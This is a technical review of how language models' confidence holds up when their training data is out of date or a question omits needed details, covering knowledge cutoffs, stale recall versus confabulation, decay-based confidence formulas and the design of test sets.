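# Calibration of language models when their knowledge is outdated or their context is missing

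## Confidence, calibration and where a model's information comes from

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It usually answers a question whether or not it has the information to answer well. A model is well calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Good calibration is harder to maintain when a fact has changed since the model's training, or when the question leaves out a detail the answer depends on.

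In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The model, a small one from Meta whose training data end in September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel. They checked the answer against records from April 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question with a missing detail. A dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog would get 150 mg, so any model that replies with a single figure has made up a weight.

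Real questions about medicines can also leave out necessary information. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. One person asked whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked, but didn't say when they had taken it. Annotators marked 42 of the questions as impossible to decide, because a necessary fact was missing or the case needed clinical judgement. The weakest model, Mistral-7B, recognised 7% of these, while the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, recognised 79%.

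### Weights and prompt

A model's information can come from both its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its prompt, which is everything the model receives when it answers.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights. Developers typically train the model on examples of instructions with good replies, then on people's preferences between replies. More recently, they have also rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

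Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that the texts, instructions and preferences used in training all carry knowledge from a particular period, and that updating a finished model is expensive and can damage what it learned before. Developers therefore update rarely, and each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data hold little or nothing. The cutoff a developer states can differ from the one evident in the model's answers, and the model is an unreliable source on its own cutoff. xAI gave November 2024 as the cutoff for Grok-4, and Pęzik and colleagues found much the same by testing the model on news events week by week. When they asked Grok-4 directly, it gave November 2023.

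The prompt holds the user's question and any standing instructions from the company running the service, and it may also include worked examples or documents. In-context prompting means supplying material this way without changing the weights. Documents often come from retrieval, in which a program searches a collection or the web and pastes what it finds into the prompt. Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated weights, but it is imperfect. A model with a search tool may not treat a question as time-sensitive, or the search may return only part of the information needed to answer.

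The distinction matters because fixing one problem may not fix the other. Retraining Llama-2 on newer text could correct the name of the coach, but no amount of retraining would supply the weight of this particular dog.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Confidence here means the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its answer is correct, not a feeling of certainty. A tester can get this number in several ways, such as asking the model for it or reading the probability the model assigns to the answer it chose. These methods can give different numbers.

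A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its mean confidence on a set of answers is higher than its accuracy on that set. Both terms describe sets of answers, so getting a single answer wrong doesn't by itself make 0.8 a bad estimate for that answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about who holds which office, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But suppose the 20 wrong answers are about the 20 offices that changed hands after the cutoff. On those questions its confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is zero, which is about as overconfident as a model can be at that confidence level. On the other 80 it is underconfident, because it got them all right. The two errors cancel out in the overall figure, which hides how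 unreliable the model's confidence is on questions about offices that changed hands.

In such cases, a model should ideally abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer by saying what is unknown, missing or possibly out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues count both a simple "I don't know" and a reply that answers part of a question and explains why it can't answer the rest. For the dog, a good abstention might ask for the weight, or give the formula and let the owner do the multiplication. Abstention is a behavior that a system can base on its confidence estimate, by abstaining whenever the estimate falls below some threshold. This helps only if the estimate falls when information is missing or outdated.

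### Wrong, uncertain, out of date, uninformed

People often treat these four as the same problem. The answers that Elbadry and colleagues collected from Llama-2 help to pull them apart.

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Had the fact changed since training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | No |
| Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | No |
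| Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Yes |
| Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Yes |
| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Yes |

An answer is wrong if it doesn't match the world. The Dynabook answer is wrong, but the passage of time since training doesn't explain the error, because the computer maker had a new owner by 2020, two years before the training data ended. Information is out of date if the facts it describes have changed since the model got it. Old information can still be right, as with the model's information about who held the Bank of England post in 2014, because that fact can't change.

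The table has no column for uncertainty, and adding one would require a separate measurement. Uncertainty is a property of the model's estimate, so a model can be sure or unsure of an answer regardless of whether it is right. The answer "Wolf" alone doesn't show whether the model was sure.

Missing information is a separate problem, because a question may have no answer until someone supplies it. A model can lack that information even if it knows the subject. When Kousar and colleagues added a sheet of official dosing facts to the prompt, accuracy rose for all eight models, but six became worse at recognising questions that couldn't be decided from the information given. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini recognised 69% of these questions without the sheet and 33% with it. The sheet supplied the dosing rules but not details such as the time of the last dose. One plausible explanation is that relevant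 facts make a question look more answerable than it is, but the experiment doesn't show why the drop occurred.

Some questions, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics, can't be answered no matter how much detail the user adds. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these from questions with an underspecified context, which lack details needed for an answer. Abstaining is right for both, but only with the second kind can the user get an answer by supplying the missing details.

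### Stale recall and confabulation

Stale recall is an answer that was true at training time but has since become false. Naming Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania is an example, because he held the office when Llama-2's training data ended but Josh Shapiro had replaced him by 2024. Confabulation is an answer that was never true. Naming Slaven Bilić as a coach of NK Lokomotiva is an example, because he is not in the list of the club's coaches that the researchers took from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

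The Tuchel answer is a slightly different case. He had coached Paris Saint-Germain but left before September 2022, so the model gave an old answer even though its training period contained a newer one. Elbadry and colleagues reserve "stale recall" for cases like this and call the Pennsylvania type "obsolete-current", a distinction that matters when reading their figures. The two look much alike to a user, since in both the model has named someone who once held the job.

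Wrong answers about changed facts are often confabulated rather than stale. In the Llama-2 test, 355 of the answers about changed facts named a past holder, and 864 named someone who does not appear in the record. For Gemma-2-9B, a somewhat larger model from Google with a later cutoff, the counts were 127 and 135. These are small models, and the mix could be quite different in larger ones. The distinction matters in practice because a stale answer was once true, so a reader who knows its date can check what has happened since, while a confabulated answer gives the reader nothing to update.

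### Missing context and outdated documents

The prompt can fail in two similar ways. Missing context is information that the answer needs but the prompt lacks, because nobody supplied it, retrieval didn't find it, or an earlier step dropped it. An outdated document is a genuine text in the prompt whose content no longer applies when the question is asked.

Suppose a search tool responds to the question about Paris Saint-Germain with a club announcement from 2019. The announcement is authentic, and a model that reads it correctly will answer "Tuchel". This is the same wrong name as before, but now the error comes from retrieval, the usual remedy for stale weights. Nothing is obviously missing from this prompt either. It contains a direct answer from a good source, and only the date shows that the answer is outdated.

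When context is missing, models tend to invent it. Kirichenko and colleagues gave OLMo 7B Instruct, an openly available model, a single sentence in which a college counselor advises Betty and James, and asked who wants to major in science or engineering. The model chose Betty and supported its answer with a quotation, supposedly from the text, about her plan to study computer science. The text contained no such line. A model can therefore confabulate the contents of its own prompt as well as facts about the world, though a reader can at least catch errors about the prompt by checking it.

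### Why a fluent tone says little

Pretraining makes a language model's answers fluent whether they are true or false. When asked which sitting president had most recently lost a re-election bid, OLMo 7B wrote a well-formed paragraph about President Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, although Clinton was never president.

A sober, professional answer can mislead more easily. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model relied on American workplace standards with higher limits and gave no hint that its knowledge might be outdated, so a reader would have had no reason to check. The European Union had set its own limit at 15 µg/dL in February 2024, after the model's probable cutoff. This case is less clear than the football one because a European limit doesn't replace an American one, and the right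 threshold depends on where the workers are.

Sometimes a model expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer. Kirichenko's team took a maths problem about a sliding ladder and removed the ladder's length. The model s1.1, which writes out long reasoning before it replies, repeatedly wrote that the length was missing, tried a few lengths anyway, and went in circles. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, option B, with no caveat. The researchers suspect that this kind of reasoning training rewards definite answers, which would explain why the answer left out the doubt.

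Asking models to rate their confidence instead of judging it from their tone helps less than one might hope. In the painkiller study, the models gave ratings from 1 to 10, which were only modestly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the questions didn't help much either. GPT-5.6-terra gave the same decision in 94% of repeated runs but was right on 55% of the questions.

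Some recent results are better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Only three replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell below the pass mark, and none of those was a real case of confident advice given without the facts. Other replies in the study did give such advice, though the study classes some of these cases as borderline because a conditional answer with proper warnings can be reasonable. A message that breaks off midway is also probably easier to recognize as incomplete than a question that reads as complete but omits a time or a weight.

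If a model's confidence falls when the information behind an answer is old or missing, users can set a threshold and treat answers below it as suspect. Confidence may not fall for changed facts, since Elbadry's team found that common measures of output confidence did little better than chance at identifying them in six small models. If it doesn't, users need some other signal to detect the error.

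## How confident a model should be when its information is old or incomplete

To judge whether a model is overconfident about old or incomplete information, a tester needs to know how confident it should have been. Basic probability gives an answer, which depends on how likely the fact is to have changed if the information is old, and on what else the question could have meant if the information is incomplete.

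### Old information

Suppose someone asks a model who coaches a football club. The answer is right today if it names the person who had the job at the knowledge cutoff and that person still has it. So the appropriate confidence is the probability that the model recalled the fact correctly, multiplied by the probability that the fact hasn't changed since. (This ignores a few rare cases, such as a coach who left and came back.)

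Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, give two examples of this calculation, for a system trained in 2018 and questioned in 2021. The system names the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building with a confidence of 0.9. There is a 5% chance that the answer changed in those three years, so the confidence should fall to about 0.85. It also names Pink as the singer of the American anthem at the Super Bowl, with a confidence of 0.8. That answer has a 90% chance of having changed, so the confidence should fall to 0.08. (A formula later in the paper multiplies by the chance that the fact *has* changed, apparently a slip, since the examples only work the other way round.)

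The simplest way to estimate the chance of a change is to assume a constant rate, so that the fact is as likely to change next month as in any other month. If r is the rate of change per year and t is the number of years since the cutoff, the probability that the fact is unchanged is exp(−rt). With c as the model's confidence that it recalled the fact correctly, this gives:

appropriate confidence = c × exp(−rt)

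Statisticians call the constant rate a constant hazard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the same curve for the chance that an AI agent completes a long task, and *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) uses it for the chance that a stored web result is still current. Combining the curve with Zhang and Choi's product is an illustration, not an established standard.

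Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answer about who the coach was at its cutoff, and 18 months have passed. If coaches last two years on average, r is 0.5 per year and exp(−0.75) is about 0.47, so the appropriate confidence is 0.95 × 0.47, or about 0.45. The answer is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Three years after the cutoff, the appropriate confidence would be about 0.21.

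The formula also works for an outdated document in the prompt, if t is the time since the document's date and c is the chance that the model read it correctly. In 2026, a club announcement from 2019 would justify a confidence of only 0.03.

### Where a constant rate goes wrong

Some facts change on a schedule, such as who is president in a country that limits presidents to a single four-year term. A president who took office six months before the cutoff is almost certainly still in office 18 months after it, while one who took office three years before the cutoff has already left. Assuming a constant rate of change, based on an average term of four years, gives a 0.69 chance in both cases that the president is still in office.

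Zhang and Choi encountered this problem with a question about Iceland's last volcanic eruption. Their system had the answer "2010" and correctly predicted that such answers stay correct for about ten years. But it didn't account for the answer already being eight years old in 2018, and a new eruption came in March 2021.

Other facts may become more stable with age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted survival curves to facts from the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and the records of 1,163 simulated patients. In almost every group of facts that changed at all, facts that had lasted longer were less likely to be replaced. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients take in courses that end on schedule. If the pattern is general, a model that assumes a constant rate of change will have too little confidence in facts that have already lasted a long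 time.

This is weak evidence about real-world facts, though. It comes from a single-author preprint, and Wikipedia editors often reword a sentence when nothing in the world has changed. A group that mixes stable and unstable facts will show this pattern even if each fact's chance of changing stays constant, because the unstable ones change first and drop out.

Measuring how often web pages change can overstate how quickly facts change. Mansoor and colleagues fitted a half-life of 22 days to pages that answer questions with "timeless" answers. When a language model checked 396 page changes, it judged that only 34% affected the answer.

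### What the model needs to know

The formula depends on how often this kind of fact changes, when the model's training data end, and today's date. An error in any of these can change the resulting confidence a lot, as this table shows for the coach example.

| What the model assumes | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|
| Two-year average tenure, correct cutoff, correct date | 0.45 |
| Four-year average tenure | 0.65 |
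| One-year average tenure | 0.21 |
| A cutoff one year too early | 0.27 |
| Today is the cutoff date | 0.95 |

Larger models seem to have a reasonable idea of which facts can change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models whether the answers to various questions would stay the same over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing gets 0.64, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, but one version of Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than guessing, at 0.37.

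This knowledge has only a small effect on how sure the models are of their answers. Pletenev and colleagues compared two common measures of output uncertainty with whether an answer could change, and found correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. So a model may correctly say, when asked, that the answer to the coach question can change, yet show little extra uncertainty when it answers. The formula also needs a rate, which a yes-or-no judgement doesn't supply, and it gives very different results for a job that lasts two years and one that lasts twenty.

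An earlier study, *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), found a similar effect in smaller models. It measured the probability that six models gave to the first token of each answer. For Llama-2-Chat, this averaged 0.88 on fixed facts and 0.79 on changeable ones. It should have dropped much more, because the model's score for correct answers fell from 56 to 32 out of 100.

As for the cutoff, Grok-4's one-year error showed that a model may not know its own.

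### Do models know what year it is?

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. One was to ask for the current year. The other was to give the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and see which verb came next. "Was" suggests that the year is in the past, while "is" or "will" suggests that it isn't. The first year for which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones is the year implied by the model's grammar.

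After instruction tuning, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. So without a date in the prompt, a model may answer as if the present were roughly its training cutoff. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where no time has passed and the confidence stays at 0.95.

Putting the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, works much better for the year a model states than for the year its verb tenses imply. One experiment tested 351 years, from 1900 to 2250, on a version of the small model OLMo2-1B trained with a year in its system prompt. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied always fell between 2019 and 2030.

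Larger models gave mixed results. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the right year every time, but the 27B model's verb tenses matched that year 53% of the time, and the 9B model's only 1% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the right year 30% of the time and used matching tenses 26% of the time.

Most of these target years are far from the present, and a real service usually needs a shift of only a year or two, which may be easier. When the OLMo model was told that the year was 2029, for example, both measures moved to 2029. Verb tense also differs from confidence in old facts. Still, the results suggest that a model can repeat today's date correctly without using it consistently, so a correct answer to "What year is it?" doesn't show that the model will discount old knowledge.

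Putting a date in the prompt also only partly controls which facts a model uses. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of questions directly about later events, and on 51% of those where a later event mattered only indirectly. Success on the indirect questions rose to 66% when the model restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. It fell to 25% when the researchers just asked the model to think step by step, possibly because the extra reasoning brought up later events.

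### Predicting how long facts last

In 2023, Zhang and Choi trained a separate model to estimate how long facts stay true. They gave BERT, a small language model from 2018, a fact followed by the word "lasting" and a blank to fill in. They trained it mainly on the start and end dates of facts in Wikidata. On facts from real search questions, its best versions came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

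They then used the predictions to lower the confidence of two question-answering systems built on 2018 data. T5 answered from its weights, while DPR looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The test had 322 questions, scored against the correct answers as of 2021, and 157 of those answers had changed since 2018. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

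| System | No adjustment | Same reduction for every answer | Reduction based on predicted duration | Confidence set to zero for every changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| DPR | 0.433 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.172 |

Predicting durations roughly halved the error, but much of the gain came from lowering confidence overall. Cutting every answer's confidence by the same amount achieved almost two-thirds of the improvement for T5 and almost nine-tenths for DPR. Predicting durations also did not make T5 better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

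Giving DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia raised its accuracy only from 17.1% to 19.6%. Its calibration error was still 0.370, well above the 0.235 it reached with the old copy and adjusted confidence. These systems are old and the test was small, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models, but a tester could apply the same method to a current model.

### What a frozen model cannot know

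The last column of the table depends on information that a frozen model doesn't have. A frozen model here has fixed weights and no search tool or new documents.

A football club's coach might leave a week after the model's cutoff, or he might stay for years. The training data are the same in both cases, so the model has the same weights and gives the same confidence when asked whether he is still the coach. It can't give 0.95 if he stayed and 0.05 if he left, so the best it can do is 0.45 in both cases.

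A model that reports 0.45 for each of 100 such clubs is perfectly calibrated if 45 of the coaches are still in place. But its confidence doesn't indicate which 45 they are, and only newer information can.

Zhang and Choi chose a confidence threshold above which T5 was right 55% of the time in 2018. In 2021, answers above the same threshold were right only 27% of the time. Adjusting confidence for how long each fact was predicted to stay true raised this to 29%, while knowing exactly which facts had changed raised it to 48%. The adjustment for predicted duration helped DPR much more, raising its accuracy from 22% to 44%.

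Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier that picks out changed facts from a model's internal activity. Their result is consistent with this limit, because they labeled which facts had changed using the April 2026 records, which the models had no access to. The models' internal activity can't contain news of an event that happened after training, but it could reflect what kind of fact this is, how recent their information about it is, or how often it has changed before, all of which help to predict a change.

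A frozen model can know about changes that were already scheduled. Pletenev and colleagues found an old test question asking which city will host the next Winter Olympics, with "Beijing" as the reference answer. By 2025 the answer was Milan. A model trained in 2021 could have worked out that "Beijing" would stop being correct in February 2022, if it also knew the date of the question.

### Incomplete information

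When a question leaves something out, the model should consider the different contexts the user might have had in mind. The appropriate confidence in an answer is its chance of being correct in each context, averaged according to how likely each context is:

appropriate confidence = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the user meant the first context, and a₁ is the probability that the answer is correct in that context. This is a standard rule of probability, used here to illustrate what a model should do.

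Suppose a user asks when their tax return is due but doesn't name a country. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the United States, 0.3 to Britain and 0.2 to Australia. It assumes the United States without saying so, answers "15 April" and reports a confidence of 0.95. That would be reasonable if the user had said they were in the United States. But the answer is wrong in the other two countries, so the confidence should be 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Even if the model assigned a probability of 1 to the American deadline being correct, its confidence should be only 0.5.

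Missing context doesn't always call for lower confidence. If the same person asks whether to keep a copy of their return, "yes" is good advice in all three countries. If it has a 0.95 chance of being right in each, the average across them is also 0.95. A model that became less confident whenever a detail was missing would be underconfident on questions like this.

The probabilities of the contexts are hard to estimate. Wikidata records how long coaches stay in their jobs, but there is no similar record of which country people mean when they don't name one. The probabilities also depend on the service, since an app for British accountants should give Britain most of the weight. A model may also overlook a context, and then its confidence will be too high even if it averages carefully over the others.

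### When a lower number isn't enough

A user who sees a confidence of 0.45 can't tell whether the model barely remembers who the coach was or remembers well but has old information. A dated answer, such as "as of 2024, the coach was X", makes clear that the problem is old information. The model can be 95% sure of that statement, and the user knows to check for changes since 2024. Dated answers work well when the model's memory is reliable and the old answer is still useful. The model shouldn't give one when it is probably confabulating, because a date makes an invented name look better researched.

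When asked in May 2023 who won the last NBA championship, ChatGPT answered that the Milwaukee Bucks were the champions as of its last update in September 2021, and recommended checking for newer results. Zhang and Choi point out that such replies give no indication of how likely the answer is to have changed. In an answer about a coach, a sentence such as "coaches at this level usually last about two years" would help the user decide whether to check.

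Asking a clarifying question is better when the user has the missing detail and the answer depends on it. In the tax example, learning the country would raise the model's chance of being right from 0.475 to about 0.95, which more reasoning about American deadlines could not do. When there are only a few possibilities, the model can save the user a step by covering them all, in this case by giving all three dates with their countries. Clarifying questions rarely help with old information, because a user who asks for the coach's name probably doesn't know whether the coach has left.

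A model can reasonably decline to answer when neither giving the date of its information nor asking the user a question would produce a useful answer. It may have little idea what the fact was, or so much time may have passed that the old answer is almost certainly wrong. It can also reasonably decline when a mistake would do serious harm and the user can't supply the missing information, as when someone asks for a medicine dose for an animal but doesn't know its weight and has no scales.

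A numerical confidence estimate is most useful to another program, which can use it to decide whether to search. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer first and searched the 2021 Wikipedia only if the estimated chance that the answer was outdated was at least 50%. This method searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, slightly more than the 19.6% it got right when it always searched.

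The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Mansoor and colleagues reuse a stored answer only if its estimated risk of being out of date is 10% or less. For stored web pages they accept up to 35%, because a model will read the pages again, alongside others, before the user sees anything.

Too much caution is also a problem. GPT-4 mentioned its cutoff or its lack of real-time information in 86% of its replies to Zhang and Choi's questions, and in 79% of its replies to the questions whose answers hadn't changed between 2018 and 2021. A user who sees the same warning on nearly every answer can't tell which ones need checking.

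## Building a test set of stale and missing information

To test whether a model's confidence is appropriate, a tester needs questions about facts that changed after the model's training data end, similar questions about facts that didn't change, and questions with a necessary detail removed. The tester has to sort the facts into changed and unchanged again for each model with a different training cutoff.

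### Finding the effective cutoff

The developer's stated cutoff is a reasonable first guess at where a model's knowledge ends. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that developers publish this date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may also cover only pretraining, while preference data collected afterwards can contain newer information.

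A model's knowledge can also end well before its stated cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define the effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best, and this date can differ from source to source. They imagine someone asking for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

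To find the effective cutoff, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A low value means the text is familiar. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month with the lowest average perplexity. For GPT-J, an early open model, this was about March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019.

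This happened because more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of the older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 still picks up copies of articles as they stood years earlier. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Questions about dated events don't require this access. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713, or about seven per week. They removed questions that a model could answer before the event, such as one asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used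 an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped. The table compares some of these dates with the dates that the developers and the models themselves gave.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
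| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

A low score can also mean that the model refuses to discuss later events even though its training data covers them, so Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately. In a possible example from Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o responded that it had no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the system prompt gave the model's cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October were already discussing a visit.

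### Why one model can have several cutoffs

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have covered the period up to early 2023, and that later training may have added a smaller amount of newer text.

Later training can change the year that a model's output implies is the present. The OLMo2 models are pretrained first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection, and their developer publishes the data for both stages. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by the 1B model's verb tenses moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second.

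Still, training stages may not explain every early drop. In the results of Pęzik and colleagues, at least eleven models from nine companies have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. It would be odd if nine companies all had a training stage whose data ended in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may hold less text about later events.

The verb-tense method is a quick alternative for base models. Across 13 of them, its estimate of when the training data ends was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which identifies the version of Wikipedia that dominates the training data, and that version can be much older than the newest text. The verb-tense method also gives one year for the whole model, so it can't show that the model's knowledge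 of football coaches ends earlier than its knowledge of presidents.

For a test about coaches, the tester should locate the cutoff with dated questions on that topic. If accuracy drops more than once, the period between the first drop and the model's release is uncertain. The weights can't contain anything from after the release date, and Paleka and colleagues consider it prudent to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. The cleanest test items are facts that were settled well before the first drop and either changed after the release or haven't changed at all.

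Choosing the wrong cutoff date puts facts in the wrong group. Elbadry and colleagues used December 2023, the date Meta states, as the cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B, while Pęzik and colleagues detected a drop in March 2023. Suppose a club replaced its coach in August 2023 and the model gives the old name. The training data should include the change if the cutoff is December, but probably couldn't if it is March.

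### Collecting facts with dates

Each fact needs a start date and, if it is no longer true, an end date. Elbadry and colleagues took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, with dates precise to the day, and turned them into 3,511 questions about the years 2010 to 2026. The facts cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies or products. They left out periods when a post was vacant and years when it changed hands partway through, since a question like "Who was the coach in 2024?" may have two correct answers.

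*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) also removed facts that were true in two separate periods, so that every date outside the recorded period was definitely wrong. This rule sensibly excludes cases such as a coach who leaves and returns. But the paper kept only facts that had lasted more than three years, and a staleness test shouldn't do this, because it would remove the facts most likely to change.

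Wikidata needs checking too. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *EvolveBench* that Wikidata's records for athletes were often inaccurate, especially when a footballer was on loan to another club. They replaced the athletes' dates with those in career records from a sports website and updated other entries by hand from Wikipedia.

The tester should choose the facts before finding out which ones have changed. On a test made up only of clubs that changed coach, a model that gave each answer the appropriate confidence of 0.45, as in the earlier example, would get every answer wrong and look badly overconfident. Drawing 400 clubs at random and then checking which ones changed coach keeps the changed and unchanged facts in their natural proportions, and the tester can still report the two groups separately.

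### Labelling the answers

Elbadry and colleagues compare each answer with the full list of people who have held the post, and sort the results into five main states. This distinguishes outdated answers from invented ones, which marking answers only right or wrong would not do.

Suppose Adams coached a club from 2016 to 2019, Brown from 2019 to 2024, and Clark has coached it since. The model's training data end in September 2022. The table shows an example answer for each state and the number of Llama-2's real answers in that state.

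| State | Year in the question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Llama-2's answers in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2017 | Adams | Adams | 279 |
| Anachronism | 2021 | Brown | Adams | 130 |
| Stale recall | 2026 | Clark | Adams | 190 |
| Obsolete-current | 2026 | Clark | Brown | 165 |
| Confabulation | 2026 | Clark | Davis, who never coached the club | 864 |

The label depends on the year in the question, so a question about 2017 counts as unchanged even though the club has since replaced its coach. Anachronism is a useful comparison for stale recall because the model gives the same outdated name in both cases, but its training data already contained the right name for the 2021 question.

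Another 1,611 of Llama-2's answers were wrong about unchanged facts and fit none of these states, and 272 were refusals, garbled text or other leftovers. Almost half of its answers therefore came from ordinary ignorance, so a tester can't assume that a small model's errors are due to outdated knowledge.

The labels also depend on how well the software matches names. It looks for an exact match first, then for looser ones such as a shared surname, and treats an ambiguous match as no match. If two former coaches share a surname and the model gives only that surname, the software may label this outdated answer as a confabulation.

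### Answer keys also go out of date

A test set built in 2026 will itself become outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular factual benchmarks against the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change, the share with an outdated reference answer ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would be marked wrong.

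Depending on the benchmark, between 17% and 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to these questions were up to date but disagreed with the old key. In a staleness test, an old key does more harm than random error because it marks as correct the outdated answers that the test should catch, so an overconfident model with outdated knowledge could appear well calibrated.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues used an automated search to find the current answers. People checked a sample of 105 of these answers and judged about 90% correct, so some of the apparent changes are probably search errors.

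The simplest precaution is to store every past answer with its dates and refresh the list on the day of the test. The tester can then compare each response with the current and past answers.

### Making a fair comparison

Changed and unchanged facts can differ in ways unrelated to staleness, such as the year in the question. If a model's training data end in 2022, no question about 2014 can concern a fact that changed after training, while many questions about 2025 will. A model that lowers its confidence whenever a question mentions a recent year will seem to recognise changed facts, although it may be unable to tell which facts tend to change.

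Elbadry and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained classifiers to detect changed facts. When they restricted the test to questions about years after the cutoff, the classifiers' AUROC fell by 0.07 on average. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random changed fact above a random unchanged one.) In this test, a changed fact and an unchanged one can both come from a question about 2025. Another option is to leave the year out of every question and give today's date in the system prompt.

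Recent facts may also be harder because fewer people had written about them when training ended. A coach appointed a month before the cutoff appears in far fewer articles than one who has had the job for five years. Difficulty also varies by subject. When Zhu and colleagues asked models who held various posts in the past, the average score was 80 out of 100 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for organisations. If most of the changed facts are about athletes and most of the unchanged ones are about presidents, the comparison will mainly measure the difference in how well the model knows the two subjects.

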